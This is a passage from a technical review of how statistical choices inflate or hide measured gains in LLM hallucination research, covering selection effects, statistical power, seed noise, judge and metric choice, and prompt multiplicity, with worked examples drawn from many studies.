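Hu and Tang also measured how selection affects reported gains. A small Qwen model started with an instruction that already worked well. In each of twenty rounds, it proposed four rewrites and adopted the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test items. With 16 items, the average reported gain over four runs was 12.5 points on one classification task and 14.1 on another. On 600 held-out items, accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 selection items, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the held-out gains were 4.3 and 1.8.

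Tuning a hallucination fix on the same questions used for its headline score inflates the gain in a similar way. DoLa requires choosing a range of layers, and ITI requires choosing a steering strength. If a researcher tries seven settings and keeps the best, *m*(7) is 1.35, so on 100 questions a useless fix appears to gain 5.4 points if the settings' errors are independent and 2.4 points if their correlation is 0.8.

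Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish which setting did best on the questions at hand from how well the whole procedure of tuning and then deploying would do on new questions. The winning score shows only the first. To estimate the second, they repeatedly split a fresh pool of questions, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them.

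The calculation for a useless fix can overstate the problem when the options differ in quality, because luck then has less effect on which one scores highest. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how far public leaderboards overstate the top score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 models tied for first at 79.2%. A score at that level has a standard error of 1.8 points, so if all 173 models were equally good and their results independent, the top score would be about 4.9 points too high. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues estimated an overstatement of 0.9 points, because most of the models were too weak to compete for first place and the models tend to succeed on the same tasks. Even so, 7 of the 13 records set on that benchmark in 2025 beat the previous record by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from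 0.09 to 3.86 points.

### Power, and why small samples exaggerate

Selection can also inflate results when each researcher runs only one specification. It is enough that significant gains are more likely to reach print.

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. A gain is significant at the usual 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gain is 2.80 standard errors, the measured one clears that bar 80% of the time, and researchers conventionally treat 80% as adequate. The smallest detectable effect is therefore

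δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.80 × SE

The smallest detectable gain is 4.3 points for the 817-question example (Sun states 4.8, which comes from using only the standard error of the baseline's score) and 11.2 points for 100 questions. Miller rearranges the formula to give the number of questions needed, which is 2.80² times the variance of the paired difference, divided by the square of the gain to be detected. At the rate of change in Sun's data, detecting a two-point gain would require about 3,800 questions, nearly five times as many as TruthfulQA contains.

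A test with low power misses most real gains and exaggerates the ones it detects. If a fix truly adds 2 points, a measured gain on 100 questions is significant only if it is at least 7.8 points, or 3.9 times the true gain. The table compares the two sample sizes.

| | 100 questions | 817 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest significant gain | 7.8 points | 3.0 points |
| Power for a true gain of 2 points | 8% | 25% |
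| Average exaggeration among significant results | 4.8 times | 2.0 times |
| Significant results with the wrong sign | 9% | 0.2% |

Gelman and Carlin proposed in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014) that researchers designing a study estimate how much a statistically significant result would exaggerate the true effect and how likely it would be to have the wrong sign. They call exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error and a wrong sign a Type S (sign) error.

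Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) applied these ideas to language benchmarks in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. In their example, a new model is 2 points better than the old one, and the two agree on 90% of items. In simulations with 500 items, power was about 25%, and significant results exaggerated the gain by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, power was nearly 80% and the factor was 1.1. If the models had agreed on 97.5% of items, 500 items would have been enough for similar power. For the same true gain, a fix that changes few answers is therefore easier to evaluate than one that changes many.

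They also compared published improvements with the smallest effects detectable on nine popular test sets. On the three smallest test sets, the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record was well below the smallest detectable effect. On MRPC, for example, the average improvement was 0.63 points, while the smallest detectable effect was 1.62 points.

### Noise from seeds and decoding settings

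If a model samples its answers, the gain also varies from run to run on the same questions. Wang found that this run-to-run noise is typically larger than the noise from the draw of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces the run-to-run noise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

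Greedy decoding avoids most run-to-run variation, but Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Doing so changes the behavior under study. It can also make scores vary more between questions, because a question that the model gets right 60% of the time can become one that it always gets right.

The most detailed measurements come from mathematical reasoning, not hallucination. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 20 random seeds each on three mathematics benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks had only 30 and 40 problems, so one problem changed the score by 3.3 or 2.5 percentage points. They reported a standard deviation across seeds of 5 to 15 points. In their later, standardized runs, the standard deviation was smaller, mostly 2 to 9 points on the short competition sets and under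 2 points on MATH500, which has 500 problems.

Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 also moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing the top-p cut-off moved it by up to 8. Running the same model on different computing clusters shifted its score on the 30-problem set by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using at least ten seeds for small benchmarks and tuning the temperature and top-p separately for each model, so that the baseline gets its best settings too.

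Their re-evaluation shows how such noise can be mistaken for improvement. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek averaged 28.7% on the 30-problem set, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Three further-trained versions, whose developers had reported strong gains, averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, and none was significantly better than the original. Someone who ran the original model ten times and reported the best run would expect a score of about 36% (28.7 + 1.54 × 4.8). The same method of calculating the effect of choosing the best run applies to hallucination fixes, but these percentages do not, because the versions differ from the original in training rather than decoding, and a greedy test on 817 questions would vary far less.

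### What the calculation leaves out

All these figures assume that the specifications differ only by chance and have equal standard errors. The second assumption often fails because results on small subsets are noisier, and so more likely to be the highest. Researchers also appear to underestimate the noise. Messing, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, so the true ones are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

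The first assumption matters more. A judge or metric may systematically favor the fix or the baseline, and choosing the most favorable one then adds to the inflation. If these systematic shifts are themselves roughly normal across specifications, with standard deviation τ, the expected best result for a useless fix becomes

*m*(*k*) × √[(1 − *r*) × SE² + τ²]

More questions reduce the standard error but not τ. With twenty specifications, *r* = 0.8 and 817 questions, the expected gain of a useless fix is 1.3 points if τ is zero and 5.7 if τ is 3 points, a value chosen purely for illustration. At that value, using 3,800 questions would lower the expected gain only to 5.6 points.

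## Experiments that change only the metric or the judge

Researchers can measure how much the choice of metric or judge shifts a result by storing a model's answers and scoring them with different metrics or judges. Because the answers stay the same, any difference between the results comes from the scoring. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) did this for hallucination detectors, which rate how likely each answer is to be wrong.

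This study tests detectors, which do not change the answer, so it does not test any fix. But research on detectors and research on fixes both rely on labeling answers as hallucinated or sound, often by comparing each one with a reference answer. Wrong labels can distort a fix's measured gain as easily as a detector's measured accuracy.

### Word overlap against a judge model

The team had two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer about 11,600 questions from the NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD datasets, then labeled every answer in two ways. One label came from GPT-4o-mini, which classified answers as correct, incorrect or refused, with refusals counted as hallucinations. The other came from ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap originally developed for grading summaries.

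ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of that series divided by the length of the answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. The score is the harmonic mean of the two. Following earlier work, the team labeled an answer a hallucination if it scored below 0.3.

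This rule penalizes long answers. If a correct answer of *n* words contains the whole of a *k*-word reference, its precision is *k*/*n* and its recall is 1, so

ROUGE-L = 2*k*/(*n* + *k*)

Suppose the reference is "Olympia". The answer "The state capital is Olympia" has five words and scores 0.33, which passes. "The capital of Washington is Olympia" has six words and scores 0.29, so it counts as a hallucination. The rule can also pass wrong answers. "Labour Party" scores 0.5 against the reference "Conservative Party" because one of the two words matches.

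The study compared six detectors. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Semantic entropy groups several sampled answers to the same question by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal states differ between the sampled answers. The team scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher hallucination score to a randomly chosen hallucination than to a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

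The table shows the average AUROC over the three collections.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
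| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

With Mistral, all six detectors did worse under the judge's labels. With Llama, three did worse and three did better.

The differences between detectors are the closest equivalent to a mitigation method's gain, because they also compare one method with another. On Mistral's answers, Eigenscore scored 3.5 points (hundredths of AUROC) higher than semantic entropy under ROUGE, but 5.6 points lower under the judge. On Llama's answers, it scored 1.2 points higher under ROUGE and 7.4 points lower under the judge. A researcher who proposed Eigenscore as an improvement on semantic entropy could therefore have reported a gain or a loss from the same answers.

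### The size of the drop

*The Illusion of Progress* reports performance drops of up to 45.9% in its abstract. That figure comes from perplexity on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The drop of 0.268 is 45.9% of the new value, but percentage changes normally use the old value as the base, which gives 31.5%. Because guessing scores 0.5, the drop could also be reported as a 76% loss of perplexity's advantage over guessing (from 0.352 to 0.084).

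It was also the largest fall among 36 comparisons (six detectors, three collections and two models). The median fall was 0.065, about a quarter as large, and AUROC rose in eight comparisons. The paper includes all 36 results, so readers can see that the headline figure is an extreme case.

To decide which labels to trust, the team asked three people to grade 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. The graders agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80). Measured against these human grades, both automatic methods had a recall of 0.957, but the judge's precision was 0.736 and ROUGE's was 0.401.

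These figures are enough to reconstruct the counts. People found 70 hallucinations among the 200 answers. The judge flagged 91 answers and ROUGE flagged 167, and each caught 67 of the 70. ROUGE therefore raised 100 false alarms, and the judge raised 24. These counts reproduce the paper's agreement scores of 0.142 for ROUGE and 0.723 for the judge.

The paper's abstract correctly describes ROUGE as having high recall and very low precision, but the section on the human study describes it as having high precision and missing many hallucinations. The counts contradict the second description, since ROUGE missed only three hallucinations.

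The 200 answers were also not typical, because the team chose them to include a balanced share of cases in which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. The counts imply at least 76 disagreements. Such a sample makes ROUGE look worse than it would on ordinary answers. On the full data, ROUGE's precision measured against the judge's labels was 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama. The judge is not a perfect standard, but these figures suggest that 0.401 exaggerates how often ROUGE's flags are wrong.

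The evidence on answer length is more convincing. Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the 0.3 threshold, whether or not they were correct. The team also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made them longer without adding information. On NQ-Open, one repetition raised AUROC under ROUGE from 0.852 to 0.935, and four repetitions raised it to 0.964.

Eigenscore correlates with answer length (0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral), which helps explain why it did so well under ROUGE, which penalizes long answers. Hallucinated answers also tended to be longer under the judge's labels, so the link with length is not just an artifact of ROUGE. With five examples of the expected answer format in the prompt, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 under those labels, compared with 0.694 for Eigenscore and 0.732 for semantic entropy.

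A hallucination fix that makes answers shorter can lead a paper to report a gain even though the model is no more accurate. If the model gives the same facts in fewer words, more of its answers pass the ROUGE threshold.

### Random and systematic scoring errors

Errors in the labels do not always change which method comes out ahead. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, worked out what happens if each label is wrong with the same probability *q*, whatever the answer:

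measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2*q*) + *q*

If 10% of labels were wrong, detectors with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 would score 0.74 and 0.66. As with pass rates, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2*q*, where *q* is the fraction of wrong labels, but the order stays the same.

Label errors can change the ranking if they are concentrated on certain kinds of answer. Eigenscore and semantic entropy swapped ranks across thousands of answers from each model, so random errors in the ROUGE labels are unlikely to explain the change.

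Ielanskyi and colleagues also measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing the scoring function. They listed 14 earlier papers on estimating a model's uncertainty, which is one way to detect hallucinations. Five used ROUGE, five used a judge model, and the other four used human grading or another measure of word overlap. They then scored 14 detection methods on several question-answering data sets and counted how often each finished in the top three. They compared each method's average result over several judges with its result under the scoring function where it did best.

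| Method | Top-three finishes, average of judges | Top-three finishes, most favorable scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| TokenSAR | 6.2% | 6.2% |

Perplexity could thus appear among the best methods more than three times as often. Even answer length, which can be measured without understanding the question, reached the top three in over half the cases. TokenSAR, which gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for meaning, was the only method that gained nothing. This experiment shows what a determined researcher could do, but it doesn't show what the 14 papers did.

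Their remedy is to compute the result separately under several judges and prompts and average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of a method's measured AUROC reached 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Averaging over four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten added little benefit. Averaging would not remove a bias that all the judges share.

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of metrics with human labels, including overlap scores, trained classifiers and GPT-4 as a judge. On five sets of human-labeled responses, GPT-4 had the highest average agreement, 0.74 on a scale where guessing scores about 0.5, but it ranged from 0.84 on one set of dialogues to 0.66 on HaluEval's questions. A metric that worked well on one benchmark could fail on another. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogues,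 scored 0.83 on one set and 0.49, no better than guessing, on another.

High agreement between metrics can also be misleading. On two data sets, two of the metrics gave the same correct label for more than 80% of responses, but only because both labeled every response a hallucination and most were. Such a metric would give every system the same score, so it could not detect any gain.

Kulkarni and colleagues also generated new responses with 37 models and five decoding methods. The decoding method had a statistically significant effect on scores in 17 of 18 combinations of metric and data set, and greedy decoding and beam search (which keeps several probable continuations at each step) generally produced fewer hallucinations than sampling. This supports the idea that large differences in decoding are visible under most metrics. Model size had a less consistent effect, which was significant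 in 14 of the 18 combinations. Models in the Gemma family, for example, often declined to answer, so they scored poorly on a measure of similarity to the source text but well with GPT-4 and Critic.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

Replacing ROUGE with a judge model removes the fixed penalty for length, but the researcher then has to choose the judge and its instructions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff built 60 judge designs by combining ten recent models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort. Each design graded the same 600 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro to very hard exam questions, with the correct answers provided for comparison.

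Accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3% across the designs, with an average of 96.5%. However, the team defined the correct verdict partly by consensus. If at least 90% of the designs agreed on an answer, the team treated the majority verdict as correct, and people resolved only the remaining 47 cases. An error that nearly all the designs shared would therefore count as correct.

The designs differed much more in leniency, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff define as the share of a judge's errors in which it passes a wrong answer rather than failing a right one. Leniency fell 28.9 percentage points, from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the most detailed one. Changing the model shifted it by up to 56.1 points. Reasoning effort had no noticeable effect on accuracy or leniency.

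These leniency shifts change a benchmark score by less than their size suggests. A judge of average accuracy makes 21 errors on 600 answers. At 81.3% leniency, it passes about 17 wrong answers and fails about 4 right ones, so the pass rate is 2.2 points too high. At 52.4% leniency, the two kinds of error nearly cancel, and the pass rate is 0.2 points too high. The change of prompt therefore moves the score by about 2 points. By the same arithmetic, a leniency shift of 56.1 points moves it by about 4.

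Differences of 2 to 4 points still matter for small gains, and they grow when the answers are hard to judge. On the 47 cases that people had to resolve, two designs that differed only in their model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) examined how such disagreements affect a comparison between two systems. The experiment used Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers to the same prompt. Yorke kept 500 pairs of answers fixed and had GPT-4.1 judge them under eight sets of instructions. The prompts cover coding and mathematics, and the judge decides which answer is better overall, so the experiment is about judges in general, not hallucination.

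Repeating the default setup moved the overall score by about a point but changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of the prompts. The changes went in both directions and mostly canceled out. Telling the judge to put accuracy first lowered the score by 0.5 points but changed 26.9% of outcomes. In earlier runs, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the score by 0.2 points and changed 38.3% of outcomes.

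Asking for a verdict without reasoning had a larger effect, though these instructions also dropped several other steps, such as writing a reference answer first. The score fell by 4.1 points, mainly because the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. For the same answers, the candidate model averaged 53.5 under the default instructions and between 49.4 and 49.9 under the four sets that asked for the verdict alone, on a scale where 50 means the two models are level.

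A stable total is reassuring for someone who only wants to know which of two systems is better. But individual verdicts are less stable, and a paper depends on them if it lists the questions its fix corrected or uses those verdicts to tune the fix.

### Rankings that survive a change of judge

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, found much more stability. They tested 46 methods that use uncertainty estimates to detect hallucinations in answers from three older open models. For three tasks from the HalluLens benchmark, they replaced the original judge, Llama-3.1-70B, with Qwen2.5-72B and kept the answers and uncertainty scores fixed. Across the nine combinations of task and model, the rankings of the methods under the two judges correlated at 0.906 to 0.995, where 1 means an identical order.

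On long answers by Mistral, the judges gave the same label in only 71.86% of cases and their quality scores correlated at 0.431, but the rankings stayed similar. Changing the metric on the long-answer task also changed many labels but left the rankings similar. For Llama-2-13B, 1,262 of 1,999 responses counted as errors when the metric was the share of claims with support, and 1,879 when it was the number of supported claims. The two sets of labels agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.192), but the rankings correlated at 0.961.

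By comparison, when detectors are ranked by their average scores in *The Illusion of Progress*, the rankings under ROUGE and under the judge correlate at only 0.49 for Llama and 0.77 for Mistral. These correlations are imprecise because there are only six detectors, but they suggest that replacing one judge with another of similar strength changes the rankings less than replacing word overlap with a judge.

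The high correlations are limited evidence about gains. Some of the 46 methods are no better than guessing, and any reasonable judge will rank those near the bottom. Two good methods can still swap ranks without lowering the correlation much, and a paper on a new fix usually compares it with methods that perform about as well. Agnimo and colleagues also did not check the second judge against human graders, so the agreement shows that the ranking is stable but not that it is correct.

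Changing the judge can also change which answers are graded. On short questions, each judge excluded answers that it labeled as refusals or could not verify. For Llama-2-7B, the original judge excluded 233 of 2,000 answers and the replacement excluded 511. Two papers that follow the same written procedure with different judges can therefore report error rates for different sets of answers.

Changing the metric did sometimes reverse the rankings. On a data set with human labels, Agnimo and colleagues ranked the methods separately for two kinds of error, statements that contradict the source and statements that the source does not support. The two rankings correlated at 0.61 to 0.93 when they scored the methods on how well they picked out responses with at least one such error. The correlation was negative for all three models when they instead scored the methods on how much quality improved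 after dropping the most uncertain responses, with quality measured by the share of the response that was wrong.

### One fix under three judges

In *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) re-scored an actual mitigation method. In their pipeline, one AI agent writes an answer and two others revise it to remove or qualify unsupported claims. The gain is the difference in score between the first draft and the final version. Gosmar and Dahl deliberately weakened this baseline by telling the first agent to answer with full confidence and avoid disclaimers.

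Of the 310 test prompts, 93 were stress tests that asked the model to elaborate on something invented, such as a 2017 "Geneva Protocol" that legalized predictive sentencing, and 217 were realistic questions with uncertain answers. The main measure was a score from 0 to 1 for how clearly an answer presented its subject as unreal or uncertain.

The original judge used the same Llama 3.1 model as the agents. Gosmar and Dahl then had Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 score the stored texts with new instructions. The table shows the change from draft to final answer on the main measure, where a positive number is an improvement.

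| Judge | Stress tests | Realistic questions | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, original instructions | +0.378 | +0.128 | +0.203 |
| Gemma 4, new instructions | +0.274 | −0.111 | +0.005 |
| Qwen 3, new instructions | +0.200 | −0.082 | +0.002 |

On the stress tests, the gain shrank by 28% with Gemma as the judge and by 47% with Qwen. On the realistic questions, it became a loss with both judges. Over all 310 prompts, this loss almost exactly canceled the remaining gain, so a paper that used only one of the new judges and gave only the overall average would have reported no gain on this measure.

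The judges' instructions affected the results, as did the models. The original judge received the draft and both revisions together. Under the new instructions, each judge received one answer at a time, with no indication of which stage had produced it. When Gosmar and Dahl ran the original Llama model with the new instructions, the overall change fell from +0.203 to −0.028.

The new judges' scores correlated more strongly with human grades than the original judge's did. Three people graded the final answers to the 93 stress tests, and Gosmar and Dahl compared these grades with each judge's scores. The absolute rank correlation was 0.48 for the original judge, 0.60 for the same model with the new instructions, 0.63 for Qwen and 0.77 for Gemma. The graders agreed only moderately with one another, and they did not grade the drafts, so the gain cannot be estimated from their grades.

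The size of the change in the other measures also depended on the judge. The density of unverified claims fell under every judge, but the drop ranged from 0.006 to 0.181 on the same texts, a thirtyfold difference.

Combining several measures into one score added another choice, which was how much weight to give each measure. One measure, a count of phrases that reveal an agent's reasoning, was lower in the final answer than in the draft. Gosmar and Dahl calculated that if this measure had more than 46.3% of the total weight, the pipeline would appear to make answers worse. They now report it separately. An earlier version of their paper reported improvements of 31.3% to 35.9%, based on a different run and with the wrong sign for one measure. The corrected improvement is 6.1% of the combined score's possible range.

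### When a judge's leniency cancels out

It may seem that a lenient judge does no harm as long as it grades both systems. The factor 1 − 2*q* for random errors does not apply here, because a lenient judge misjudges wrong answers and right ones at different rates. Let *a* be the share of hallucinated answers that the judge passes and *b* the share of sound answers that it fails. If the true pass rate is *p*, then

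measured pass rate = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + *p*(1 − *a* − *b*)

If *a* and *b* are the same with and without the fix, the first term cancels in the subtraction, and

measured gain = true gain × (1 − *a* − *b*)

For example, suppose a judge passes 10% of hallucinated answers and fails 2% of sound ones. If a fix raises the true pass rate from 60% to 70%, the measured rate rises from 62.8% to 71.6%. The judge overstates both scores but understates the gain (8.8 points instead of 10). Leniency that is the same before and after the fix therefore does not inflate gains. As long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%, it also cannot reverse a gain, except by adding noise.

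A poor metric can severely shrink a measured gain. In the human-graded sample from *The Illusion of Progress*, ROUGE passed 3 of 70 hallucinated answers and failed 100 of 130 sound ones. At those rates, a true gain of 10 points would have appeared as 1.9 points under ROUGE, compared with 7.7 under the judge. Both figures are probably too low for ordinary answers because the team oversampled disagreements.

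Leniency stops canceling when the judge's error rates differ between the two systems. Suppose the fix has no effect on accuracy, so that *p* is the same with and without it. The measured gain is then

(1 − *p*)(*a*₁ − *a*₀) − *p*(*b*₁ − *b*₀)

where the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for with and without the fix. If 60% of answers are correct and the judge passes 10% of wrong answers from the baseline but 20% of wrong answers from the fix, it creates a gain of 4 points. This can happen if the fix makes the model hedge and the judge is more forgiving of hedged answers.

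The error rates differ if a different judge graded each system, as happens when a paper compares its own results with a baseline score copied from an earlier paper. The shifts in leniency that Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured would then be large enough to create or hide a gain of 2 to 4 points.

The same judge can have different error rates on the two systems, because a fix changes the style of the answers. ROUGE fails sound answers more often when they are long, so a fix that shortens them lowers *b*. The original judge in Gosmar and Dahl's study gave an average score of 0.74 to answers that discussed the topic but didn't say whether the invented item existed. Gemma gave the same answers 0.18 and Qwen 0.07. A fix that produces more of these evasive answers would therefore gain much more under the original judge. Metrics that ignore informativeness can also reward evasive answers.

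A judge may also favor answers from a related model. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test, at least 96.6% of the errors that Gemini 3.7 Flash made as a judge were in favor of the answers. Those answers all came from another Gemini model, so the test can't show whether the judge favors its own family or is just lenient. A family preference would largely cancel out if the same model wrote the answers with and without the mitigation, but not if a different model revised them as part of the mitigation.

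Unequal error rates could explain why judges sometimes disagree about whether a fix helps. In Sun's re-test, for instance, one learned adapter scored +1, −3 or −21 points depending on the judge setup.

To check for the problem, a team would need people to grade a sample of answers from both systems, so that it can estimate *a* and *b* separately for each. The sample has to be fairly large. If the judge passes 10% of one system's wrong answers and 20% of the other's, the difference is only two standard errors with 100 wrong answers from each. Few teams do this. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a survey of language generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge model explicitly validated it against human judgment.

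## Experiments that change the prompt, the question format or the subset

Unlike a new judge, a new prompt makes the model produce new answers. Many individual answers can change while total accuracy stays almost the same. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) calls this prompt multiplicity.

### Steady totals, changing answers

A model shows prompt multiplicity on a benchmark if it answers at least one question differently under two equivalent prompts. Ganesh and colleagues measure this in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of questions on which at least two prompts lead to different choices. Self-consistency is the probability that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same choice on a given question. They treat the model as consistent on a question if this probability is at least 0.8.

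Suppose a model picks option A under 18 of 20 prompts and option B under the other two. Two randomly drawn prompts then agree with probability (18 × 17 + 2 × 1)/(20 × 19) = 0.81. The model is consistent on this question, but the question still counts toward ambiguity. Trying more prompts can raise ambiguity but cannot lower it.

The team tested 16 open models, released between 2021 and 2024, on multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the range across models on three of these benchmarks. Wiki-FACTOR tests facts from Wikipedia, and Med-HALT consists of medical questions.

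| Benchmark | What the team varied | Accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 50 orders of the six sample questions | 20–39% | 0.7–1.3 points | 14–23% |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 10 paraphrases | 30–53% | 0.8–1.5 points | 37–48% |
| Med-HALT | 20 orders of the answer options | 28–40% | 0.2–1.4 points | 31–70% |

On Med-HALT, ambiguity was above 50% for 10 of the 16 models. Llama-2-13B-Chat's choice changed on 60.5% of the questions, even though its accuracy was 34.8% with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points.

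The 60.5% can include switches from one wrong option to another as well as changes between right and wrong. A model that always picked the first option listed would have an ambiguity of nearly 100% and score no better than guessing under every order. In a true/false test, every changed choice is a change between right and wrong. On one such test, eight older models were right about half the time and changed their verdict on 98 to 100% of the statements across 50 prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 92.8% of the time and changed its verdict on 12.8% of the statements.

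Total scores stay steady because changes on individual questions cancel out. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, independently for each question and prompt, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of only 1.6 points across prompts, even though the verdicts under any two prompts would differ on about half the questions.

Some of the instability may come from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompts. When they scored the probabilities of the answer options, Gemma-2's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model graded its written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Ganesh and colleagues also scored by probability, so their ambiguity figures may overstate how much a model's written answers would change.

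Hua and colleagues also had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. Even with human grading, the verdict changed between right and wrong at least once across the 12 prompts for 12% to 48% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

### Two equally accurate prompts

The following invented example shows how this can affect a gain. A 1 means a right answer.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Right |
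|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, prompt A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Baseline, prompt B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Fix, prompt A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The fix gains 10 points over either baseline, but the variance of that gain depends on the baseline. For pass/fail scores, the variance is the share of questions on which the two verdicts differ, minus the squared gain. The fix differs from the prompt A baseline on one question, for a variance of 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09, and from the prompt B baseline on three, for a variance of 0.3 − 0.01 = 0.29.

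The same 10-point gain would therefore need more than three times as many questions for the same precision. At these rates on 817 questions, the smallest detectable gain would be 2.9 points against the prompt A baseline and 5.3 against the prompt B baseline. This problem arises when a paper copies its baseline from earlier work that used another prompt, or when the fix comes with its own instructions. It also makes lists of questions that a fix "corrected" weaker evidence, because changing the baseline's prompt from A to B corrects two answers and spoils two others without any fix.

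The wording of the fix itself can have a larger effect. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, Sun found that greedy decoding scored 61.0%, while two versions of self-critique scored 73.5% and 65.5%. The gain was thus 12.5 or 4.5 points, depending on the wording of the request for a revision.

### Detectors and retrieval

Ganesh and colleagues also used consistency to separate errors that persist across prompts from errors that depend on the prompt. On TruthfulQA, most errors persisted, as one would expect from questions about common misconceptions. On Med-HALT, many more answers depended on the prompt. Sampling more prompts can expose prompt-dependent errors but not persistent ones.

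The team then tested four hallucination detectors. For each model, they compared the average detector scores of right and wrong answers, then those of consistent and inconsistent answers. On TruthfulQA, none of the detectors significantly separated right from wrong answers, but all four separated consistent from inconsistent ones. Across the three main benchmarks, 6 of 12 tests for correctness were significant, compared with 11 of 12 for consistency. The paper concludes that detectors find consistency and not correctness, which is too strong given the six significant results for correctness. Still, a fix that acts only when the model is uncertain will probably miss many persistent errors.

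Retrieving documents reduced errors overall but turned some persistent errors into inconsistent answers, because rewording a question can change which document is retrieved. In one example, the model usually gave 1992 as the year a Florida bar owner retired. With retrieval, it corrected this to 1989 only when the document contained the right year, and its self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45. On Wiki-FACTOR, the retrieved document varied for 69 to 75% of the questions with inconsistent answers, but for only 24 to 29% of those the model consistently got right. The difference was much smaller on FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, where the document varied for most questions in every group. A re-test of a retrieval system should therefore reword the question before the search.

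### One benchmark, four formats

Results on TruthfulQA can depend heavily on the question format. In the original multiple-choice format, the researcher computes each answer's probability separately, so the model never sees the options side by side. *TRACESTEER* (2026), a paper on activation steering, still reports MC1 and MC2 scores calculated this way, along with results for open-ended answers graded by a judge.

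Even this form leaves open how to score an answer. *TRACESTEER* adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, while Ganesh and colleagues adjust for length. If a four-token answer averages −1.0 per token and a ten-token answer averages −0.6, the short answer has the higher total (−4 against −6), but the long one has the higher average.

MC2 also refers to two different scores. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) defines it as the share of probability that goes to the true answers. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) defines it as the percentage of questions on which the true answers get more probability than the false ones. If a fix raises the true answers' share from 49% to 51% on every question, MC2 rises by 2 points under the first definition and by 100 under the second.

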